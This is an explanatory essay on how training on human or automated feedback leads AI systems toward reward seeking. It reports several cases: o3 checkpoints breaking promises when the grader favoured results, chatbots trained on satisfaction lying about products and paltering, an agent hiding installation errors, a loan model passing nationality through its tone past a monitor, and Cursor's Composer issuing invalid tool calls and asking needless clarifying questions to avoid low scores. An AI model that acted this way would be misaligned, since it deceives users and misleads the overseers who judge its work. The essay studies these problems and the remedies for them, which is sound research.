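Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so these are not the versions OpenAI released. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader over users or developers. Its choices changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers.

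The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could complete the task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these results:

| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
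| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version therefore kept its promises when it believed the grader valued honesty, and usually broke them when it believed the grader valued results. Anyone who tested it only with a grader that valued honesty would have concluded it was trustworthy.

The researchers checked the method on models whose behavior they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, and its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, differed far less from its ordinary version, but Redwood had already judged that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

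Reading a model's reasoning would catch only some of this behaviour. In separate tests, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%, so in at least some cases they did so without mentioning it.

These experiments used automated graders rather than thumbs ratings, so they do not show that ChatGPT learned to pursue users' approval in 2025. The result may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. A single attempt with a different model does not refute the o3 result, but reinforcement learning apparently does not always make a model more attentive to its grader.

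### Would more varied training help?

Training on a wider range of tasks is an obvious way to discourage habits that please only one grader, but it may also encourage the broader habit of working out what any grader wants. *Physics of RL* explores this hypothesis with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires variety to grow by a roughly constant factor.

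A formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) suggests why. It applies to a common training method in which the model attempts each task several times and learns from the attempts that score above the group's average. With each batch of attempts, a behaviour gains

κη × π × Ā,

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far those attempts score above average, and κη is a constant that depends on the training set-up. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task equally. A trick that works on only one of them will appear in about 1% of attempts at most, whereas a model can try to guess what the grader wants in all of them. If both score equally far above average, the general strategy can gain up to 100 times as fast. With only two kinds of task, the advantage would be at most twofold.

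But doing what the user actually wants is also a general strategy, so variety in tasks favours it too. Which of the two strategies spreads faster depends largely on the tasks where the grader makes mistakes, because those are where the two differ. If users reward a comforting falsehood over an unwelcome truth, pleasing them has the advantage on those tasks, and adding more tasks rated the same way would not remove it.

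A trait can also spread without being rewarded itself, as accuracy can when raters reward only coherence. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a small simulation that rewarded only the quality of an answer. A second trait spread when it was made more common among good answers, and became rarer when it was made more common among bad ones.

Much of the debate about such effects is still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test the competing arguments.

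Developers can look for some of these effects before training. The Beam report found that a behaviour's starting frequency predicted its spread better when combined with its advantage under the reward. Before adding thumbs ratings to the reward, a developer could measure how often a model flatters users and how much higher those answers score. For GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to measure this with the combined reward, since each change looked beneficial on its own.

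## Training on simulated outcomes instead of immediate ratings

Some people who sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it once they saw the result. Waiting for outcomes before collecting ratings can take years, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm to get better ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the outcome instead. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), an AI model predicts what the user would do after a conversation and what would follow. The rater sees this prediction before judging the answer.

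### Foresight value and hindsight value

Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess its consequences. Liang and colleagues call the utility this person expects the foresight value, and contrast it with a hindsight value:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s)

Each sum runs over the possible states of the world s, such as a television having or lacking 8K resolution. U(s) is the utility the user can expect in that state, given what they will do after the conversation. b(s) is the probability the rater gives the state after hearing the AI's answer. w(s) is the state's probability according to a world model, a model that predicts facts and the results of actions.

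A false claim can raise b(s) for the states the rater hopes for, but it cannot change w(s), because the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The answer still affects U(s) by influencing what the user does, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading to a decision with better outcomes under the world model's predictions.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. Buying an unsuitable set has a utility of −1, buying nothing has 0, and buying the cheapest suitable set would have 1. If the chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest set is 8K, the customer is 90% sure the claim is true and buys the set.

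| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | Buys the set | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |
| Truth | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on the foresight value rewards the lie, and training on the hindsight value rewards the truth.

The world model does not have to be perfect. If it gives a probability e that the set has 8K resolution, whatever the chatbot claims, the lie has a hindsight value of 2e − 1, and telling the truth scores higher as long as e is below 50%. Consistent errors are more dangerous, because if the world model overrates one brand, training will teach the chatbot to steer customers towards it. Hindsight simulation removes the reward for misleading the rater about the facts, but it can still reward the chatbot for exploiting the world model's mistakes.

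Liang and colleagues also prove that a rater who sees far enough ahead judges almost as well as one who sees everything. They assume that the reward at each step lies between fixed limits, that each further step counts less by a factor γ below 1, and that raters choose between two outcomes according to the preference formula given earlier for RLHF. If raters see N steps beyond the conversation, the unseen remainder can change the difference between two answers by at most

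γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 with ten steps and 0.05 with 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 after 50 steps, so the guarantee is weak when distant consequences matter a great deal, as with a pension. The proof also assumes that the outcomes shown to raters are accurate.

### Training chatbots in a simulated shop

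Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise customers in three settings: a shop, restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each customer had one absolute requirement and three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the features, though some were unspecified, while the customer had to ask about them.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose which of two chatbots had given the more satisfactory service. For each setting, the researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons and used 10,000 of them for training.

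They calculated the true utility from the product data. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable item scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a suitable television bought for 500 would score 0.8 if the cheapest suitable one cost 400.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1. "Partial hindsight" means the judge learned how the purchased item turned out, but nothing about the other items. PPO trains the chatbot with a reward model, as in standard RLHF, while DPO trains it directly on a fixed set of comparisons.

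| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, the chatbot's own small model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, ratings rose steadily during training while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers ended up with an unsuitable product, because no other result scores below zero. With partial hindsight, utility rose during training and became positive, even when the weaker world model simulated the outcomes. With full hindsight, which gave the judge complete information, ratings and utility were closely aligned. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, and hindsight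 again improved utility.

A second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what the chatbots had learned to claim. The researchers varied the information Llama-3-8B had about whether the cheapest item had the feature the customer wanted. Before training on immediate satisfaction, the model claimed that the item had the feature in 11.8% of cases where the feature was absent and 20.9% of cases where the product data did not specify it. After training, it did so in 67.9% and 84.5% of those cases. Its answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it had kept much of its knowledge of the products but had stopped reporting it reliably.

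Checking claims for accuracy would not catch everything such a chatbot learned. The same paper measured paltering, or misleading someone with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. With other kinds of misleading language held constant, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the customer's utility before training. After training, the loss was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for claims made without evidence.

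### What happened with real people

In the main human study, 200 participants played the customer in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

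| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost equal first ratings, so an A/B test of satisfaction, like the one OpenAI ran on its GPT-4o update, would have shown little difference between them. The first rating correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback.

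The study was also artificial. Participants spent about five minutes on it, bought nothing with their own money, and chose their questions from a short menu with answers the chatbots had generated in advance. There were only ten scenarios, and the significance tests counted the 20 people who shared each one as separate observations, which further limits the evidence. Still, the difference in utility is large, and people showed the same pattern as the simulated customers.

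### Effects outside the shop

Both kinds of training changed how the model behaved on tasks that had nothing to do with shopping. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on the shop and then gave it standard tests of truthfulness and privacy:

| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding invented content, average of four tasks (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
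| Recognising invented answers to questions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Recognising invented content in summaries (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Changing answers to suit the user's stated preference (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusing to reveal private information (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

In the two recognition tests, most of the gap exists because immediate feedback made the model worse, since hindsight training improved on the original model by only one or two points. The change in sycophancy is also small. The results for privacy and the first truthfulness measure are better evidence that behavior learned in the shop can carry over to other tasks.

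### Was it hindsight or better information?

A television's resolution is already known when the customer asks about it, so a rater with the product list could have caught the lie before the purchase, just as a department official could have checked Deloitte's footnotes. In the shop experiments, raters with hindsight had product information that raters giving immediate feedback lacked. The results therefore show that this information matters, but they don't show that simulating the purchase works better than checking the chatbot's claims against the list.

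Simulation is more useful when the answer can't be looked up in a list. If a coding agent chooses an outside library, a world model would have to estimate whether volunteers will still maintain it in two years. A developer could average many such simulations, which would reduce the effect of luck that makes a single real investment outcome hard to interpret. But the average is only as good as the world model's forecasts, and the shop experiments do not test forecasting over long periods. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query to a world model may not capture processes with many stages.

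The models are also small, date from 2023 and 2024, and were rewarded only for the customer's satisfaction. Companies usually combine several reward signals, some of which may penalise false claims. The size of the drop in utility is therefore weak evidence of how immediate ratings affect a current commercial model. A better model might improve the simulated outcomes, but it might also become better at finding the simulator's weaknesses.

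### How realistic are simulated users?

RLHS also depends on the simulated customer behaving like a real one. Liang and colleagues checked this with ten scenarios from their training data, each judged by 30 people. The model preferred the same chatbot as the majority in all ten, and 95% of its actions matched people's. The ten matches are encouraging, but they are also compatible with a true agreement rate of only about 70%.

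Other tests have had mixed results. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) tested prompted models on records of 31,865 real online shopping sessions, and they predicted only 11.86% of people's actions correctly. Predicting each action on a website is much harder than choosing among three products, so this figure does not contradict the 95%. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulators given a profile of the user produced ratings that correlated with human judgments at about 0.7 in maths tutoring and document writing.

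The choice of simulator can also affect who benefits. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in four countries on retail tasks. An AI agent's measured success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a chatbot trained with simulated users might serve those customers worse without the developer noticing.

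The most direct test of training against simulated users comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a model told to role-play a user, as in RLHS. Another was the same model further trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won only 51% of comparisons with its untrained version, although its scores had improved during training. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58%.

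Using a larger role-playing model did not help. Suh and colleagues suggest that role-playing models are too cooperative and predictable, so the assistant never learns to deal with confusing or impatient users. In a separate benchmark, the gap between the two assistants was largest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, with no significant gap in maths or coding. This may explain why RLHS still helped real people, since its customers had one clear requirement and three options.

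Suh and colleagues did not simulate what happened after the conversation, so their experiment tests only the part of the method that involves the user. Nobody seems to have repeated RLHS with a current model and outcomes that take months to appear. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes collecting feedback from real users over time instead. That would avoid the simulator's errors, but it would be slower and still miss harm that users never notice.

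### When the rater sees only part of what the AI did

A customer may remain unaware of a loss even with partial hindsight. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight called option A the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The true utility was 770 / 950 = 0.81, but the simulated outcome confirmed only that the racks were adjustable. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, which can still reward a chatbot for concealing prices.

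Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this kind of blind spot mathematically. In their model, the AI system sees everything, while the rater sees only some of what happened and guesses the rest. For any piece of work, the rater may overestimate or underestimate its true value. Averaged over many pieces of work,

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation.

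Suppose that training on ratings produces behaviour that looks better to raters than the truly best behaviour but is worse. Raters must then either overestimate it more than they would the best behaviour or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation that makes behaviour look better "deceptive inflation". They use "overjustification" for behaviour that reduces underestimation but makes the outcome worse in another way, such as a student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that at least one of the two must occur, assuming that the same events always look the same to the rater and that raters make consistent choices given their beliefs, apart from random error.

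In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent can run the installation with a command that hides error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one −6, and skipping the installation 0. If the log mentions neither the program nor an error, a rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent skipped the installation values the work at 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2. This is higher than the −5 for a visible failure, so the agent gets a better rating by hiding the error.

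A developer who knows exactly what raters see and believe can sometimes correct for their limited view. This correction led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. In other cases no correction is possible, because different goals would produce the same ratings. For example, if a successful installation looks the same to the rater with or without the command that hides errors, the developer can't learn from any number of ratings how much the rater would mind the command.

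Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem, in which raters mispredict what will happen after the conversation, from that of Lang and colleagues, in which raters miss part of what has already happened. Hindsight can help with both, since a user who later tries to run the software will discover that it is missing. But raters also see only part of a simulated outcome, and the dishwasher case shows how a chatbot can gain from the part they don't see.

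### The case for approval in advance

Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that rewarding outcomes creates a different danger. A system that earns reward for distant results can learn a plan whose steps each look harmless but together cheat the evaluation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their remedy, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, changes what each step earns:

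ordinary training: reward now + discounted rewards from all later steps

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of the step

The overseer approves a step if it seems likely to help later, without seeing what actually follows. The system can still learn to plan ahead, as long as the overseer understands why each step is useful. But it gains nothing from preparing a trick that earns reward only later, because the later reward never counts towards the earlier step.

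In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and code that passed them without solving the task. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on independent tests the researchers had withheld.

In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to pass on the nationality through its tone. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the model described the same finances more negatively. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost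 nothing. The model trained with MONA did not learn to signal nationality this way.

The cheating returned when approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result to reward the rewritten application. The model in training once again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to it. They cite this as a concrete example of how hindsight feedback can fail. They also rank six ways to construct approval from safest to least safe. Simulated outcomes come fourth if the overseer carries out the remaining steps and fifth if the AI does, and ordinary reinforcement learning comes sixth.

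### What each method assumes about the overseer

RLHS assumes people predict consequences poorly but can recognise a bad outcome when they see one. MONA assumes they can judge a plan in advance but might mistake a corrupted outcome for a good one. Each assumption fails in the other method's main example.

In the television shop, the chatbot lies in a single answer, so MONA has no later steps to cut off. An overseer who believes the lie will approve it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot prevent this kind of sycophancy and leaves a system with an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. They recommend other solutions, such as tools that help overseers evaluate answers. An overseer with the product list, for instance, would reject the lie before anyone bought the television.

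In the loan experiment, the decisions turned out to be correct, so a rater who saw only outcomes would have no reason to object. More accurate simulation would not help, because the outcomes are already accurate. The problem is how the model reached its decisions, and someone has to look at that process to object to it.

This suggests using hindsight for short pieces of advice whose results a developer can simulate well, and advance approval for long tasks in which an agent can influence its own evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems, because people can still detect and correct most reward hacking, and because overseers approving steps in advance may reject a good one that they don't understand. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would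 have had little chance of learning that move.

MONA may work much less well when approval is imperfect. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a small grid game from the MONA paper in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original researchers' data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with perfect approval produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% and no cheating. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best version also produced no cheating, but it produced the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of runs. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training, since that agent had 1,536 training steps and the original ones had about a million. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that the learned overseer prevents it, because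 an agent that has barely learned to push a box into the hole has had little chance to learn to block the camera.

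## Cursor's coding model, trained on whether users keep its edits

Simulated customers may behave differently from real ones, but a company with enough users can train on their behavior instead. Cursor does this with Composer, the coding model it built for its own editor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that the computer a coding agent works on is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore records how users respond to Composer's work and turns those responses into a reward signal.

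Jackson and his colleagues were describing their own company's product and published few details. SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August. The editor was renamed Grok Build in November, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

### From accepted suggestions to kept edits

Cursor had already trained a simpler model on live use. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

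0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing nothing when p is below 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that increase is relative, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

A programmer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion is rating it at handover, usually before running the code. For Composer, which carries out whole requests, Cursor also looks at what happens afterwards. It collects billions of tokens (units of text) from sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs tests to check that the model hasn't unexpectedly got worse and, if the results are good, releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

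The speed matters because this kind of training works best on data from the model's current version. Data from an older version may contain mistakes the model no longer makes. Jackson and his colleagues warn that training on older data would also make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor doesn't publish the reward formula, though it says that part of the reward comes from the model's edits. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes two measures that Cursor uses to test changes to the software around its models. "Keep Rate" is the share of an agent's changes that remain in the code after fixed intervals. The other measure uses a language model to judge from the user's replies whether they were satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably was, and one who pastes in an error report was not. Composer's reward probably uses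 similar signals.

Cursor used live training to improve Composer 1.5 and measured the results in an A/B test. Edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no starting rates, sample size or margin of error, and does not state how long an edit had to last to count as persisting. If 80% of edits persisted before and the increase is relative, the new figure would be 81.8%. Some users may have been happier simply because the model was faster. Like OpenAI's test of its GPT-4o update, this one seems to have measured success with the same kind of signal the model was trained to improve.

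### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer learned at least two ways to protect its reward without doing better work. An agent reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

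Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking too many a disadvantage, so without a correction the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, though it does not explain how.

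In both cases, Composer could avoid a bad score by leaving the task undone. Tab's reward is designed to let the model avoid a bad score by suggesting nothing, because an unwanted suggestion interrupts someone who is typing. But a user who has asked an agent to fix a bug gains nothing from a broken tool call.

Judged by the share of edits that users keep, the model would have seemed to improve when it asked needless questions. Suppose users make 60 easy requests and keep 95% of the resulting edits, and make 40 hard requests and keep 50%. If the model attempts everything, users keep 77 of 100 edits. If it answers every hard request with a question, they keep 57 of 60. The share kept rises from 77% to 95%, although users end up with 20 fewer useful edits. Cursor's A/B results do not include how often each version made edits.

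Jackson and his colleagues argue that such tricks are harder for a model to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. They write that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. That is plausible for the two tricks they found, since users soon notice when an agent has not edited anything, but less plausible for a fault that nobody notices for months. They also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model "by definition", but that condition is hard to meet.

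### An hour later is still early

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That gives the user time to run the code and find an obvious bug, but maintenance problems take much longer to appear. Devin's undefined variable in Firecrawl, for example, went unfixed for 42 days. A company that releases a version every five hours could release about 200 in that time. A penalty for the bug would then arrive long after the model that wrote it was out of date, a mismatch the short cycle is meant to avoid.

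Cursor expects the delay to grow as agents take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would judge a complete result rather than a single edit. Even so, the delay would be hours rather than months.

GitHub similarly moved away from judging Copilot's code completions by immediate acceptance alone, according to *The road to better completions*, GitHub's own account of the product. The original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began counting the characters that users accepted and kept.

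The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model offers ten suggestions of 10 characters each and users accept six, while another offers ten of 60 characters each and users accept four. The first has the higher acceptance rate, at 60% against 40%. But if users keep everything they accept, the first adds 60 characters to the final code and the second adds 240.

GitHub reports that its new model achieved 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. It does not say how long a character had to remain to count as retained. Counting characters also favours long suggestions. An early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote too many comments, and GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones. GitHub doesn't say that the retention measure caused the excess comments, but the measure might not have revealed them, because an unnecessary comment breaks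 nothing and a programmer may never delete it.

### When an early signal can replace a late outcome

Kept edits and retained characters are surrogate measures, and medical statisticians have long studied when such measures are valid. It is not enough for the early signal to be correlated with the late outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, requires that once the early signal is known, knowing which treatment a patient received tells us nothing more about the late outcome:

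P(late outcome | early signal, treatment) = P(late outcome | early signal).

The signal must also help predict the outcome. Roughly, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the signal, so a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. For example, blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol, which act by another route.

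Prentice also discusses breast screening, where a diagnosis of advanced cancer is a possible surrogate for death. For the surrogate to be valid, screened and unscreened women with such a diagnosis must have the same risk of death, and so must screened and unscreened women without one. The definition of "advanced" has to include nearly all dangerous cancers but be narrow enough that screening makes no further difference to the women it includes. The interval cancers counted in MASAI would have to pass a similar test, and Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" that many measures could.

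Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early signals. Researchers use older data, in which both the signals and the late outcome are known, to learn how well each signal predicts the outcome. They then apply those predictions to a new experiment in which only the signals are available so far. In the simplest case,

predicted late effect = Σ (effect on each signal × that signal's weight in the older data).

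This gives the right answer under three conditions. Assignment to the treatment must be random, or as good as random after adjusting for known differences. The signals taken together must satisfy Prentice's condition. They must also predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California by setting aside the long-term results from one of its four sites, Riverside. Using employment records from the first six quarters and data from the other three sites, they came close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than with the long-term results.

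### Why unread edits break the link

For Composer, the treatment is a change of model version, the early signal is whether the user keeps an edit, and the late outcome might be whether the edit needs repair within a year. Prentice's condition requires that kept edits need repair equally often, whichever version wrote them.

Suppose users keep 80 of every 100 edits by the old version and 82 of every 100 by the new one. If 4% of the kept edits later need repair in both cases, the old version leaves 76.8 sound edits and the new one leaves 78.7. If the new version's repair rate rises to 7%, it leaves only 76.3, so users keep more edits but end up with fewer sound ones. A rate of about 6.3% would cancel the gain. Xia and Miller's finding that agent-written code lasted about as long as human code but probably needed more repairs shows that similar survival can accompany different repair rates,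 although they compared agents with people rather than two versions of one model.

The repair rate could rise because an edit may persist whether the user read it and found it good or never read it at all. A model can therefore raise its keep rate by writing better code or by writing code whose faults are harder to notice. For example, an error handler that hides every failure leaves the user with no error report to paste into the chat. By Heule and Katz's measures, the edit would stay in place and the user would move on, apparently satisfied. Cursor does not report that Composer has learned to do this, but these two measures alone would not reveal it.

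Older data can also mislead a developer who tries to estimate the link between kept edits and maintenance costs. In an abandoned project, edits stay in place and go unrepaired because nobody works on the code. If the data included many such projects, kept edits would look like a strong sign of low maintenance costs, even if raising the keep rate did nothing to lower those costs. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden common causes of this kind can invalidate a surrogate even when the treatment's whole effect passes through it.

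Early signals often predict later results in other online products. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with effects measured on day 63. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, though the predictions identified only 65–79% of the changes that the later data showed to be worth launching. However, Netflix's early signals were earlier measurements of the same quantity measured on day 63. An edit's survival after an hour may similarly predict its survival after two months, but it may not predict the cost of maintaining the edit, which is a different quantity.

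*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts from 15 online platforms agreed that the effects of changes to a platform seldom switch direction over time. The exceptions included changes to how a platform judges the quality of content. Facebook switched off some quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. Their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Code that looks finished but is hard to maintain could plausibly follow the same pattern.

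### Data that could test the link

For each edit, a developer would need the model version, the early signal and any later repairs. Cursor has part of this because it already tracks whether edits remain after fixed intervals. It would also need to know which later changes were repairs and, ideally, whether the user had opened the edit before keeping it. Cursor could detect a repair made in another editor only if it had access to the project's later history.

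The developer could randomly assign whole projects to one of two versions of the model and leave them there for six months or a year. Assigning individual users would be less reliable, because colleagues work on the same code and one version might repair the other's mistakes. The developer would compare how often edits with the same early signal later needed repairs. If kept edits from the newer version needed more repairs, the signal would have missed part of the harm.

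Cursor should have enough edits for this test. If edits were independent, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the repair rate from 4% to 5% would require about 6,700 kept edits per version. In practice it would require more, because edits in the same project are related. The bigger drawback is that some customers would stay on an old model for months while others got improvements several times a day.

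Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a surrogate without at least some long experiments like this, and that even a validated surrogate may not stay valid. They describe a platform that finds people active after seven days tend to be active after 60, and then sends notifications every seven days. The notifications raise seven-day activity without creating the lasting interest it used to indicate. Training a model on kept edits puts similar pressure on that signal with every update, so the developer would have to repeat the experiment on newer versions.
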